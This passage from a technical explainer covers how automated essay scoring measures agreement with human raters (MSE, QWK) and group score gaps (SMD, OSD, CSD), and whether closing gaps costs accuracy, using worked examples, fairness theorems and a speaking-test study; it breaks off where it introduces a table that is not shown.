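# Fairness and accuracy in automated essay scoring: does reducing group score gaps cost agreement with human raters?

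## How computers score essays, and how agreement and group gaps are measured

Automated essay scoring (AES) is the scoring of essays by computer. The idea dates from the 1960s, and large exams such as the GRE and the TOEFL now use it, often alongside human raters. Most AES programs are built to predict the score a trained rater would give, so developers judge a program mainly by how closely its scores match human ratings. They also check whether it gives higher or lower scores than the raters do to some groups of writers, such as second-language writers, racial groups or students from poor families.

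Suppose a program agrees well with human raters across a whole state writing test, but its scores for English language learners (ELLs, students still acquiring English) average a third of a point below the raters' scores. The developer could try to correct this in several ways, such as adding points to ELL essays, refitting the program with a penalty on the difference, or collecting more ELL essays to fit it on. Whether the corrected program would agree less with the raters than the old one did depends partly on how agreement and the score gap are defined, and researchers use several definitions of each.

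### How developers build a scorer

Human raters first score a large sample of essays against a rubric, a written description of what an essay at each score point looks like. Developers then divide the essays into a training set, which software uses to estimate a scoring rule, and a test set, which they hold back to check the rule on essays that weren't used to fit it. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), from ETS, the testing company behind the GRE and the TOEFL, recommends choosing among candidate rules without the test set and using that set only to evaluate the chosen rule.

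In the older design, a computer scores an essay using features, which are numbers that specialists have devised to match the rubric, such as counts of grammatical errors or measures of organisation. The score can be a simple weighted sum of these features, with weights that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the human ones. One program that ETS describes had ten features and did not allow negative weights, so a higher value on a feature could never lower a score. Another had so many features, many of them short word sequences, that its developers used a more flexible fitting method, which predicted better but was harder to explain.

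Developers now use language models for much of the feature-building. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) orders the designs by how easily a person can trace a score back to the essay. Scores based on handcrafted features are among the easiest to trace. Scores are harder to trace when a fitted rule predicts ratings from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. Developers can also fine-tune the language model by adjusting its internal parameters on human-scored essays. Scores are hardest to trace when developers give a general model the rubric and the essay and ask for a score. Such a model has not been fitted to human ratings unless the developers first fine-tuned it on some.

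Developers train a prompt-specific model on answers to one essay question, or prompt, and use it only for that prompt. A cross-prompt model scores answers to prompts it was not trained on, so human raters don't have to score a new sample of essays for every prompt, but agreement with human raters is harder to achieve.

Any of these designs can produce a score gap between groups, even without information about who wrote the essay. Essay length is the standard example. Better writers tend to write more, so length predicts human scores in almost any sample. In *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017) accept length as a sign of fluency but warn against models that rely on it too heavily. If one group writes shorter essays of the same quality, a model that gives length a large weight will score that group too low.

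### Measuring agreement

Write H for the human score of an essay and S for the machine score. Here are five invented essays, two of them by ELLs:

| Essay | Writer | H | S | S − H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ELL | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | ELL | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | other | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | other | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | other | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (S − H)². Only essay 2 has a nonzero error, so the MSE is 1/5, or 0.20 squared score points. Whether 0.20 is good depends on how widely the scores vary.

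Correlation is the covariance of S and H divided by the product of their standard deviations. For these essays, the covariance is 0.40 and the variances are 0.56 for the machine and 0.40 for the raters (dividing by five throughout), which gives a correlation of 0.85. A uniform shift does not change the correlation, so it would still be 0.85 if every machine score were one point lower.

The measure that AES research reports most often is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It can be written

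QWK = 1 − E[(S − H)²] / (var S + var H + (mean S − mean H)²)

where E stands for the average over essays. The numerator is the MSE. The denominator is the MSE to expect if someone shuffled the machine scores and dealt them out to the essays at random, so QWK is the share of that chance-level error which the scorer avoids. The machine's mean in the example is 2.8 and the raters' is 3.0, and the denominator comes to 0.56 + 0.40 + 0.04 = 1.00. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.20/1.00 = 0.80.

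*Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for ETS's open-source evaluation software RSMTool, gives the same quantity as twice the covariance over the same denominator. The two forms are equal because the MSE is that denominator, var S + var H + (mean S − mean H)², minus twice the covariance. Taking the full point off every machine score lowers QWK from 0.80 to 0.33 but doesn't change the correlation.

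MSE and QWK can rank scorers differently. For a given correlation r, MSE is smallest when the machine scores spread less than the human ones, with a standard deviation r times as large. At the same correlation, QWK is highest when the machine's mean and standard deviation match the raters', as Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. Models fitted to minimise squared error bunch their scores toward the middle. In one of ETS's case studies, the standard deviation was 0.96 for the raters and 0.70 and 0.75 for two versions of the engine. A correction that also changes the spread of the scores can therefore appear to reduce accuracy on one measure but not on the other.

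Typical QWK values appear in Casabianca and colleagues' 2024 paper, which compares e-rater, ETS's feature-based engine, with GPT-4, an early large language model that received the rubric but no scored examples. QWK with the raters was 0.88 for e-rater and 0.76 for GPT-4 on GRE essays, 0.84 and 0.67 on a test for trainee teachers, and 0.60 and 0.55 on the TOEFL. QWK tends to be lower on short score scales, so comparisons across tests need some care.

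### Three different gaps

People who talk about a "gap" in essay scores may mean any of three quantities.

The raw score gap is the difference between two groups' average scores from a single scorer. In the example, the raters gave the ELL essays an average of 2.5 and the other three essays an average of 3.33, a raw gap of 0.83. The machine's raw gap is wider, at 1.33.

The machine-human difference within one group is a separate measure. The machine's average for the two ELL essays is half a point below the raters' average, and for the other three essays the averages are identical. Researchers usually report this difference in standard deviation units, as a standardized mean difference (SMD), but they do not all compute it the same way. Dividing the half point by the standard deviation of the human scores gives −0.79. For subgroups, RSMTool now rescales human and machine scores separately,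 so that each set has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the whole sample, and then averages the difference within the group. This gives −0.28 for the ELL essays. It also gives +0.19 for the other essays, although the machine scored them exactly as the raters did, because rescaling removes the machine's overall severity and its wider spread. An SMD is hard to interpret without knowing which calculation produced it.

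*The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) proposed a companion measure, the overall score difference (OSD). OSD is the share of variance in the signed error S − H that a regression on group membership alone explains. In the five essays, it is 37.5%. OSD covers all groups in one number, but it has no sign, so it does not show which group the machine underscores. Small groups also have little effect on it. If a group makes up 2% of the writers and its machine scores are 0.3 standard deviations below the raters' scores, OSD will be about half of one percent when errors are of typical size.

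The remaining kind of gap is between groups whose essays received the same human score. Essays 2, 3 and 4 all have a human score of 3, but the machine gave 2 to the ELL writer and 3 to the others. Loukina and colleagues measure this gap as the conditional score difference (CSD). They predict S − H from the human score, then add group membership to the regression and record how much the explained variance rises. Here it rises by 64 percentage points, compared with 37.5% for the OSD, because the ELL writers as a whole include one whom the machine scored correctly. A scorer with no such difference is group-blind, meaning that its errors do not depend on the writer's group once the human score is fixed.

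Their third measure, overall score accuracy (OSA), compares the size of errors across groups, regardless of direction. It is the share of variance in the squared error (S − H)² that group membership explains. If a scorer is a point too high on half of one group's essays, a point too low on the other half, and correct for everyone else, the group's average error is zero, but OSA still detects that its scores are less accurate.

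The effect of the developer's correction on agreement depends on which gap it is meant to close. Adding half a point to both ELL essays makes that group's average machine score equal to its average human score and raises QWK from 0.80 to 0.86. The machine score of the ELL essay that raters gave a 3 would still be half a point below those of the other essays with a human score of 3, so this correction closes one gap but leaves another. Adding 1.33 points instead would remove the machine's raw gap but lower QWK to 0.41.

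### Why equal averages are not the usual goal

Testing researchers call a test fair if differences in scores come only from differences in the construct, the set of skills the test is supposed to measure. They mostly do not require essay scores to meet statistical parity, the condition that groups receive the same distribution of outcomes, although it is the first demand in many debates about algorithmic fairness. Madnani and colleagues give the example of an English test, where test-takers whose first language uses the Roman alphabet have an advantage. That advantage is acceptable because reading the alphabet is part of knowing English, but an advantage from a better monitor in the test centre would be unfair.

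On this view, some raw gaps are expected because schools, money and time to study are unequally distributed. Loukina and colleagues leave statistical parity out of their measures for that reason. Forcing equal averages would hide any difference in writing skill that unequal schooling had produced. But Madnani and colleagues add that anyone who finds a difference large enough to matter in practice must investigate whether something outside the construct is causing it. The argument also relies heavily on the assumption that a raw gap in human scores reflects a real difference in writing, and raters can share a bias.

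### Screening thresholds, then and now

Developers have long screened scoring models against cut-offs from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012), which gives guidelines for high-stakes tests that combine human and automated scores. Casabianca and colleagues' 2023 memorandum restates the cut-offs as a QWK or correlation between machine and human raters of at least 0.70, a QWK less than 0.10 below that between two human raters, and an SMD under 0.15. The threshold is 0.70 because a correlation of that size, when squared, means that the machine accounts for about half the variance in the human scores. For subgroups, Loukina and colleagues cite a tighter SMD limit of 0.10, beyond which a difference needs a closer look. The five-essay scorer would pass on QWK but fail badly on the SMD for ELL writers.

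ETS's 2021 guidance keeps these numbers but gives them less weight. ETS says that no single threshold suits every test and that cut-offs should inform a wider judgement about a model rather than decide whether it passes. For subgroup differences, the guidance still mentions 0.10 or 0.15. It tentatively suggests the same values for differences between groups at the same human score, for which there is no settled rule yet. For overall agreement, ETS prefers the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which measures how well the machine predicts the true score, meaning the average an essay would receive over many ratings. The usual minimum is 0.70, and above 0.95 ETS regards machine and human scores as largely interchangeable.

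In one of the guide's case studies, a testing program had built separate models for five prompts. For two of them, the SMD of a racial or ethnic group exceeded 0.10 but was within the 0.15 limit. The program kept the prompt with an SMD of 0.12 because the group was small and a review of the question found no fairness problem. It dropped the prompt with an SMD of 0.145 because the group was large, the wording of the question was potentially troublesome, and the model agreed poorly with the raters (a QWK of 0.50, compared with 0.85 between two raters).

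Any cut-off is hard to apply to small groups because their SMDs vary more by chance. The better of the two engines in ETS's other case study had an MSE of 0.36, and the human scores had a standard deviation of 0.96. With those values, the SMD for a group of 100 writers has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so an SMD of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. ETS recommends confidence intervals for this reason. For scorers built on large language models, Casabianca and colleagues' 2024 paper argues that SMDs are insufficient on their own, because so little is known about how these models arrive at a score. It recommends checking several definitions of fairness whenever human ratings are available.

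### Public essay collections with demographic data

For a long time, outside researchers could not run these checks on the standard public data. The essays from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a scoring competition that the Hewlett Foundation sponsored, came without any information about the writers. Madnani and colleagues had to invent native languages for the writers so they could demonstrate their software. Three newer collections make these checks possible.

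*A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation* introduces PERSUADE 2.0, a collection of over 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, on 15 prompts. Some prompts supply source texts and others do not. Each essay has a single overall score from 1 to 6. According to the Learning Agency's *Improving Student Writing Through AI*, the collection also includes the writers' gender, race or ethnicity, grade, ELL status, disability status and, for part of the collection, economic disadvantage, defined by eligibility for programs such as free or reduced-price school lunch. The Learning Agency has also set a competition on labelling and rating the parts of an argument, where entries were compared on a composite of accuracy, efficiency and fairness across racial, ELL and economic groups.

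ASAP 2.0 is the successor to the Hewlett data. *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality* (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, 2025) describes its roughly 25,000 essays, in which American secondary students argue from source texts. The dataset includes demographic data and the consistent scoring rubrics that the original lacked. It also uses a scale from 1 to 6.

ELLIPSE is smaller and contains only essays by English learners, so researchers cannot use it to test whether a scorer treats them differently from other students. *The English Language Learner Insight, Proficiency and Skills Evaluation (ELLIPSE) Corpus*, by Crossley, Tian and colleagues, describes 6,482 essays from grades 8 to 12 on 29 prompts. Two raters gave each essay an overall score from 1 to 5 and six further scores for skills such as grammar and vocabulary. The corpus also records each writer's gender,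 grade, economic status and race or ethnicity. About 72% of the writers are Hispanic, 12% Asian, 8% Black and 7% white, and 70% are economically disadvantaged. If a researcher holds back a fifth of the essays as a test set, only about 100 of them will be by Black students, and in a group that small an SMD of 0.10 may be noise.

Before the ELLIPSE raters discussed their larger disagreements, their agreement on the overall score was 0.60 on unweighted kappa, which gives no credit for near misses. The compilers then removed 2,408 of the original 8,890 essays because the ratings fitted their statistical model of raters and texts poorly. Agreement figures from the remaining essays probably overstate somewhat how well an automated scorer would match human raters in a real test, which would also include essays like those removed.

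## What the mathematics says about closing score gaps

A short argument suggests that making scores fairer must make them less accurate, but it holds only under conditions that essay scoring often fails to meet, and it applies to some score gaps much more than to others. Researchers often describe fairness and accuracy as conflicting. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) says they often do, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, write that "to become fair, an algorithm must sacrifice prediction accuracy".

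### Why a constraint cannot improve the best model

Suppose a developer picks the weighted sum of ten features that has the lowest MSE on a set of essays, then picks again with the added requirement that the average error for ELL writers be zero. Every weighted sum that meets the requirement was also available the first time, so the second choice cannot have a lower MSE. It has the same MSE when a model with the lowest MSE already meets the requirement. The same reasoning applies to any fairness requirement and any measure of agreement, and to a penalty on the gap in place of a strict requirement. Johnson and McCaffrey (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*, therefore expect constraints and penalties to reduce accuracy somewhat in most cases.

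The argument compares models from one class, on one set of essays, by one measure, and it starts from the best model in that class. Real scoring models are rarely the best in their class. A developer who fine-tunes a language model adjusts its parameters in many small steps and stops without knowing whether a better setting exists. If another setting has both a smaller gap and better agreement, a fairness penalty may happen to lead to it.

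The test essays also differ from the training essays, and the model that best fits the training set has usually learned some patterns that occur there only by chance. If the training set includes only thirty ELL writers and their long essays happen to be weak, the model may learn a relation between length and score that doesn't hold for ELL writers in general. A constraint that prevents this raises the training error but may lower the test error.

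Developers can also enlarge the class of models by adding better features or using group membership as an input. The best model in the larger class may have both a smaller gap and a lower MSE than the best model in the old one. Because MSE and QWK can rank scorers differently, a correction that raises MSE may still raise QWK.

### Splitting the error by group

The MSE has two parts:

MSE = Σ p × (variance of S − H within the group) + Σ p × (mean of S − H within the group)²

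Here p is a group's share of the writers, and Σ sums over groups. The left-hand part measures how much errors scatter around their group's average. The right-hand part measures how far those averages are from zero, so it comes entirely from the machine-human differences within groups.

In the five-essay example, the ELL errors had a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 0.25, and the other errors were all zero. ELL writers are 40% of the sample, so the variance and the squared mean each contribute 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 to the MSE of 0.20. Adding half a point to both ELL essays removes the squared-mean part and halves the MSE. *FairTree* (2026), a method for auditing models by subgroup that uses essay scoring as an example, also separates bias from variance and treats both as possible fairness violations.

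It follows that closing the machine-human gap in each group always lowers MSE, provided that the scorer may add a different constant for each group and the developer knows the right constants. Either condition may fail. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the developer estimates a group's mean error from 100 essays, the estimate has a standard error of 0.06. If the true mean error is smaller than that, correcting it with the estimate will raise MSE on average. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) points out that the law may forbid direct use of a sensitive attribute, or that the attribute may be unavailable when the model makes its prediction.

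### One scorer, three outcomes

In a larger invented example, human scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Group A has 80% of the writers and group B has 20%, and B's average human score is 0.6 lower than A's. The average human score is therefore +0.12 for A and −0.48 for B.

The scorer is group-blind and correlates 0.8 with the raters. It is also the best linear scorer, meaning that no rescaling of its scores would lower the MSE. That is true only if its variance equals its covariance with the human scores, and with a correlation of 0.8 both must be 0.64. So the machine score is

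S = 0.64H + e

where e is noise unrelated to the human score or the group. The MSE is 0.64 + 1 − 2 × 0.64 = 0.360, and QWK is 1 − 0.360/1.64 = 0.780. The machine averages are 0.64 times the human ones, or +0.077 for A and −0.307 for B, so the machine's raw gap is 0.384. The scorer underscores A by 0.043 on average and overscores B by 0.173.

If the developer now adds 0.043 to every A score and subtracts 0.173 from every B score, each group's mean machine score matches its human mean. The MSE falls by 0.8 × 0.043² + 0.2 × 0.173², or 0.0075, to about 0.353. The machine variance rises from 0.640 to 0.674 because the groups are now further apart, and QWK becomes 1 − 0.3525/1.674 = 0.789. Agreement improves on both measures, but a B essay now scores 0.216 lower than an A essay with the same human score, where previously there was no difference.

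The developer could instead remove the raw gap by shifting each group's machine scores to an average of 0. The mean errors are then −0.12 for A and +0.48 for B. They add 0.8 × 0.12² + 0.2 × 0.48² = 0.0576 to the within-group part of 0.3525, so the MSE is about 0.410. The machine variance drops to 0.616, and QWK is 1 − 0.410/1.616 = 0.746.

| Scorer | Machine's raw gap (A − B) | Difference in mean error (B − A) | Difference at equal human score (B − A) | MSE | QWK |
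|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | 0.384 | +0.216 | 0 | 0.360 | 0.780 |
| Shifted to human means | 0.600 | 0 | −0.216 | 0.353 | 0.789 |
| Raw gap removed | 0 | +0.600 | +0.384 | 0.410 | 0.746 |

All three results come from one formula. If d is the machine's raw gap and its overall average matches the raters', then MSE = 0.3525 + 0.16 × (0.6 − d)², where 0.16 is the product of the two group shares. MSE is lowest when the machine's raw gap equals the raters' gap of 0.6. Widening the machine's raw gap from 0.384 to 0.6 therefore improves agreement with the raters, and narrowing it from 0.384 reduces agreement.

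Which of the first two scorers is fairer depends on the definition of fairness. The group-blind one has the property that Johnson and McCaffrey call separation. They contrast it with sufficiency, where the human score does not depend on group once the machine score is fixed. Suppose an admissions officer sees only the machine scores, and two applicants both have a score of 0. If scores are normally distributed, raters would give an average of 0.045 to the A essays that the group-blind scorer marks 0, and −0.179 to the B essays, a difference of 0.22. After the shift to human means, that difference shrinks to about 0.01, so the shift gives up separation and almost achieves sufficiency. Johnson and McCaffrey consider both definitions reasonable for tests but reject statistical parity as too strict.

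A general theorem shows that no classifier, such as one that makes pass/fail decisions, can have both properties. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) credits the theorem to Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) and gives two exceptions: perfect prediction, and groups with equal base rates (here, equal proportions of writers who deserve to pass). *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* calls such exceptions trivial. Neither exception is likely on a writing test.

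### Shrinkage, and why a better scorer can be fairer

The group-blind scorer overscored group B because of shrinkage, the bunching of least-squares scores toward the middle. Shrinkage makes scores too high for weak essays and too low for strong ones. A group with many weak essays is therefore overscored on average, and a group with many strong essays is underscored.

If the overall mean is 0, a group-blind least-squares scorer with correlation r with human scores gives essays with human score H an average machine score of r²H. A group whose human average is μ therefore has a mean error of (r² − 1)μ. Johnson and McCaffrey derive the same formula with the true score in place of the human score. With r = 0.8 and μ = −0.48, the mean error is −0.36 × −0.48 = +0.173, as before.

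This seems to happen in practice. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), which tests a small language model, reports inflated predictions for lower-scoring minority groups. It attributes the inflation to regression to the mean, made worse by the small number of essays from those groups. That explanation is plausible, but a model that favoured a group's style of writing would produce the same averages.

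If shrinkage causes the difference in mean error between the two groups, a more accurate scorer reduces it. The difference is (1 − r²) × 0.6, so raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts it from 0.216 to 0.114. MSE also falls, from 0.360 to 0.190, and QWK rises from 0.780 to 0.895. But the raw gap in machine scores widens from 0.384 to 0.486, so anyone looking only at that gap would conclude that the more accurate scorer was less fair.

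### When OSD and CSD cannot both be zero

In the example, the group-blind scorer has an OSD (from group differences in mean error) of 2.1% and a CSD (from group differences at equal human scores) of zero. Shifting each group's mean score to its human mean reduces OSD to zero but raises CSD to 2.0%.

For a linear least-squares scorer this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose CSD is zero, so that the average machine score at human score H is a + bH in both groups. A group's mean error is then a + (b − 1)μ, where μ is its average human score. If the groups differ in average human score, their mean errors can be equal only when b = 1. But least squares makes b equal to r², the squared correlation between machine and human scores, which is 1 only when prediction is perfect. Loukina and colleagues, whose simulated scorers all come from linear regression, likewise find that their fairness measures agree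 only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same distribution of human scores.

A developer who gives up least squares can bring both OSD and CSD to zero. Dividing every score in the example by 0.64 turns S into H plus noise, so the average machine score is correct at every human score and in both groups. The correlation is still only 0.8, and the MSE rises from 0.360 to 0.563. QWK remains at 0.780 because, for a given correlation, it is the same for a machine standard deviation of 0.8 as for one of 1/0.8 = 1.25. A program that judged its scorer by QWK alone would therefore miss that individual scores had become considerably noisier. On a real scale from 1 to 6, the rescaling would work less well because some of the stretched scores would fall outside the scale at both ends.

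A milder version of this has been common practice. According to Johnson and McCaffrey, when Williamson and colleagues recommended the SMD as a fairness check, ETS often rescaled its machine scores to match the mean and variance of the human scores. In the example, this means dividing the machine scores by 0.8. The difference in mean error falls from 0.216 to 0.120, QWK rises to 0.800 and MSE rises to 0.400. Rescaling therefore makes the scorer fairer, but its accuracy improves by QWK and worsens by MSE.

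The analysis so far has treated the human score as exact. Suppose instead that a fifth of its variance is random rater error, so that two raters correlate 0.8 with each other. The machine then correlates about 0.89 with the true score, as a single rater does. If the machine is group-blind given the true score, ordinary shrinkage produces a difference in mean error of only 0.120, and rescaling to the human variance removes it completely. Johnson and McCaffrey show that rescaling removes the difference whenever machine and rater are equally good measures of the true score.

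Rater error also distorts CSD, even for a machine that reproduces the true score exactly. Among essays with the same human score, those from the lower-scoring group are more likely to have had a lenient reading, so their true scores are lower on average. With the numbers above, the machine would score B writers 0.127 lower on average than A writers with the same human score. For this reason, Johnson and McCaffrey criticise the regression that Loukina and colleagues use, and propose errors-in-variables regression, which uses essays with two ratings to estimate the rater error and correct for it. Without such a correction, a small CSD is weak evidence that a scorer disadvantages anyone.

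### The price of equal score distributions

General theorems on how much accuracy is lost by making regression fair mostly concern the raw gap. In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) study demographic parity, also called statistical parity, which is stricter than equal averages. They assume the scorer may use group membership, and they measure lost accuracy relative to the best possible predictor given the features and the group.

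Their result relies on a distance between two score distributions, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. To compute it, line up the two groups by rank, so that the median writer in one is next to the median writer in the other, and average the squared differences between the paired scores. The theorem states that the smallest possible increase in MSE is

min over ν of Σ p × W²(group's distribution of best predictions, ν)

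where ν is the common distribution that all groups will share and W² is the squared distance. The ν that achieves the minimum is called the barycenter, a kind of average of the group distributions.

Under the optimal rule, a writer's score depends on their percentile within their own group. The writer receives the average of the scores at that percentile in every group, weighted by group share. In the example, the best prediction is −0.48 for the median B writer and +0.12 for the median A writer, so both would receive 0.2 × (−0.48) + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0. The rule never changes the order of writers within a group.

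When the groups' score distributions have the same shape and differ only in their averages, closing the gap adds error equal to the two groups' shares multiplied together and then by the squared gap, or 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6² = 0.0576. The second and third scorers in the table differ by this amount. The added error would be larger if the groups also differed in spread.

Better features do not reduce the error added by removing the gap. The best predictor given features and group has the same average as the raters in each group, however weak its features, so removing a human gap of 0.6 always adds at least 0.0576 to the MSE, even for a perfect scorer. But if a developer also improved the features enough to reach a correlation of 0.9 before the correction, a scorer with no raw gap would have an MSE of about 0.246, below the original's 0.360.

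Le Gouic and colleagues reached the same result independently. They prove a lower bound on the loss of accuracy for any class of scoring rules, and show that the bound is exact when the fairness requirement concerns only the distribution of scores in each group. Their remark about sacrificing accuracy makes sense in this setting, but it does not carry over to the machine-human gap. The best predictor that knows the group already has a mean error of zero in every group, so requiring this does not reduce accuracy. Newer work still builds on the theorem, including *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), which extends the approach to causal definitions of fairness.

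Partly closing a score gap adds much less error than closing it fully. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, measure unfairness by the same weighted squared distance. They prove that leaving a fraction α of the unfairness in place adds (1 − √α)² times as much MSE as removing all of it. For groups with equally shaped distributions, halving the raw gap leaves a quarter of the unfairness, so α = 1/4 and the increase in MSE is a quarter of the full increase. In the example, cutting the gap from 0.6 to 0.3 would add 0.0144 to the MSE, and removing the remaining 0.3 would add another 0.0432. The models on this trade-off curve form the Pareto frontier for MSE and raw gap. Chzhen and Schreuder also show that more training data cannot reduce the added error below this curve.

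These results apply when the scorer is given the writer's group. Divol and Gaucher examine what happens when the scorer must produce equal score distributions for two groups without that information. The loss of accuracy cannot be smaller in this case, since a developer who may use group membership can also choose to ignore it. Divol and Gaucher find no explicit formula for the optimal rule, but they prove that it depends on the best prediction from the features alone and on an estimate of which group the writer belongs to, so it still treats writers differently according to their estimated group.

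For essays, the guess about a writer's group could be quite good. Loukina and colleagues cite work showing that software can identify a learner's native language from a written or spoken response. A scorer trained to equalise group scores could therefore give weight to a feature because it indicates the writer's background, even if it has little to do with writing quality. Divol and Gaucher also prove that the optimal rule does not always preserve order within a group. If two essays come from the same group, the one with the better predicted human score can receive the lower machine score because its language looks more typical of the other group.

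## Simulated scorers and a speaking test: improving one fairness measure at a time

A simple proof shows that OSD (group differences in average error) and CSD (group differences among people with the same human score) conflict, but not how large the conflict is on a real test or how much agreement with human raters a developer gives up by reducing one of them. Loukina and colleagues measured this on recorded answers from an English speaking test. Their method also works for essays, because OSD, CSD and the SMD need only a human score, a machine score and a group for each answer. Like older essay scorers, their engine added up features using weights fitted to human ratings. The features are less relevant to essays because many measure pronunciation and fluency, which probably depend more on a person's native language than most features of a typed essay do.

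The sample has 26,710 answers from 4,452 test-takers, with 742 native speakers each of Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Each person answered six questions, speaking for up to a minute on each, and raters scored the answers from 1 to 4. Everyone took one of two versions of the test, and both were used in all the regions so that a difference in difficulty between them could not be mistaken for a language effect. Loukina and colleagues fitted their models on three quarters of the answers and tested them on the rest. Average human scores ranged from 2.29 for Japanese speakers to 3.35 for German speakers.

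### Four simulated scorers

Loukina and colleagues first built four artificial scorers, so that they knew in advance which ones used group information. Each was a linear regression fitted to the human scores, and only the input differed. The first used a random number, the second used the human score plus a little noise (standard deviation 0.2), and the third used the human score plus more noise (0.5). The fourth used the test-taker's native country and the country where they sat the test, but nothing from their spoken answers.

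| Simulated scorer | Correlation with raters | SMD, German | SMD, Japanese | OSD | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | −0.78 | +0.63 | 18.9% | not significant |
| Near-perfect | 0.97 | −0.02 | +0.02 | 1.2% | not significant |
| Good | 0.83 | −0.13 | +0.11 | 5.8% | not significant |
| Demographics only | 0.44 | +0.93 | −0.70 | 0.2% | 20.7% |

The good scorer is group-blind because everyone's score received the same kind of noise, but it still exceeds the SMD limit of 0.10 for German and Japanese speakers. The cause is shrinkage, which is strongest at the ends of the scale. Answers that raters gave a 1 came out 0.35 standard deviations too high on average, and answers they gave a 4 came out 0.29 too low. Raters gave a 4 to 41% of the German speakers' answers and a 1 or 2 to 63% of the Japanese speakers' answers. To confirm this explanation, Loukina and colleagues drew 2,700 test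 answers with the same mix of human scores in every language group. In that subset, all scorers except the demographics-only one had SMDs below 0.02 in size.

For a group-blind least-squares scorer, this SMD should equal (r − 1) times the group's average human score, measured in standard deviations from the overall mean, because the SMD uses rescaled scores. German speakers averaged about 0.79 above the mean and Japanese speakers about 0.62 below it, so the formula gives −0.13 and +0.11, which match the table. It also implies that a group-blind scorer with the usual minimum correlation of 0.70 will exceed the 0.10 limit for any group more than a third of a standard deviation from the mean.

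The demographics-only scorer has a lower OSD than the near-perfect one. It gives people from each country roughly the average human score for that country, so its average errors are close to zero, even though it cannot distinguish fluent speakers from struggling ones. Its SMDs are large because rescaling stretches a narrow range of machine scores and pushes the group averages apart. CSD does expose the problem, but a developer who used OSD alone would choose this scorer, which ignores the answers, over one that correlates 0.97 with the raters.

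### Three versions of a working engine

The real engine transcribed each answer by speech recognition and computed 77 features of delivery and language use, none of which measured content. The baseline version used one weighted sum of these features, fitted to all the training answers. A second version used a separate weighted sum for each native language, so a Korean speaker's score came from a model fitted only to Korean speakers.

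For the third version, Loukina and colleagues removed some of the model's 77 features. They first calculated how much of each feature's variance native language explained beyond what the human score explained. This share ranged from under 0.1% to 11%, with a median of 3.4%. They then dropped every feature above 3% and refitted the model with the remaining 34.

| Version | Correlation with raters | OSD | CSD | SMD, German | SMD, Japanese |
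|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 features | 0.71 | 1.7% | 6.2% | +0.08 | −0.26 |
| One model per language | 0.72 | not significant | 13.5% | +0.35 | −0.24 |
| 34 features | 0.67 | 4.5% | 3.0% | −0.07 | −0.18 |

Removing features halved CSD but lowered the correlation by 0.04, so the share of human-score variance the engine explained fell from about 50% to 45%. It also made OSD worse. Fitting a model per language removed the significant differences in average error without lowering agreement, but more than doubled CSD. OSA, which compares the size of errors across groups, stayed between 0.2% and 0.4% in all three versions, so it is little help in choosing between them.

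OSD rose after the feature removal because two effects had partly cancelled each other in the baseline. The baseline engine gave German speakers 0.16 points more, and Japanese speakers 0.33 points less, than Spanish speakers with the same human score. Shrinkage pushed German speakers' scores down and Japanese speakers' scores up. Removing features reduced the differences at equal human scores but left the shrinkage in place.

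Going further would probably have raised OSD again. For a group-blind least-squares scorer, OSD equals (1 − r²) times the share of human-score variance that lies between groups, where r is the scorer's correlation with human scores. That share is 18.9% here, the same as the OSD of the random scorer, which gives nearly everyone the same score. The formula gives an OSD of 5.9% at a correlation of 0.83, close to the 5.8% in the simulation, and 10.4% at 0.67. A version with no group dependence and features weak enough to give a correlation of 0.67 would therefore have had more than twice the OSD of the 34-feature model.

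The loss of 0.04 is large for a test set of nearly 6,800 answers and is unlikely to be chance. But it is better read as an upper limit on the loss needed to reduce CSD this much, because a developer who kept all 77 features and constrained CSD directly might achieve the same reduction with a smaller loss. The study also did not include a model with 43 features removed for some other reason, so part of the loss may come from having fewer features. It tested only one cut-off, on one test.

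Loukina and colleagues don't rank their definitions of fairness in principle, but they say a high-stakes international test could not accept an engine that scores equally proficient people differently by group. This counts against separate models. For the good simulated scorer, which would lower the German speakers' average from 3.35 to 3.16, they recommend improving accuracy, especially at the ends of the scale. Looking for a problem specific to German speakers would waste effort, because the engine doesn't have one.

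### How much of the CSD is rater error

The study treated the human scores as correct. Most answers had only one rating, and when there were two, they correlated at only 0.66, which is lower than the baseline engine's correlation with the raters. If rater errors are independent, about a third of the variance in the human scores is random error. This error alone produces a CSD, even if the scorer's results don't depend on group once the true score is known.

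The table gives a rough estimate, calculated from the published averages, of how large this effect could be. For each group, it shows the difference in machine score from Spanish speakers with the same human score. The first figure is the difference rater error alone would produce, and the second is the difference Loukina and colleagues measured for the baseline.

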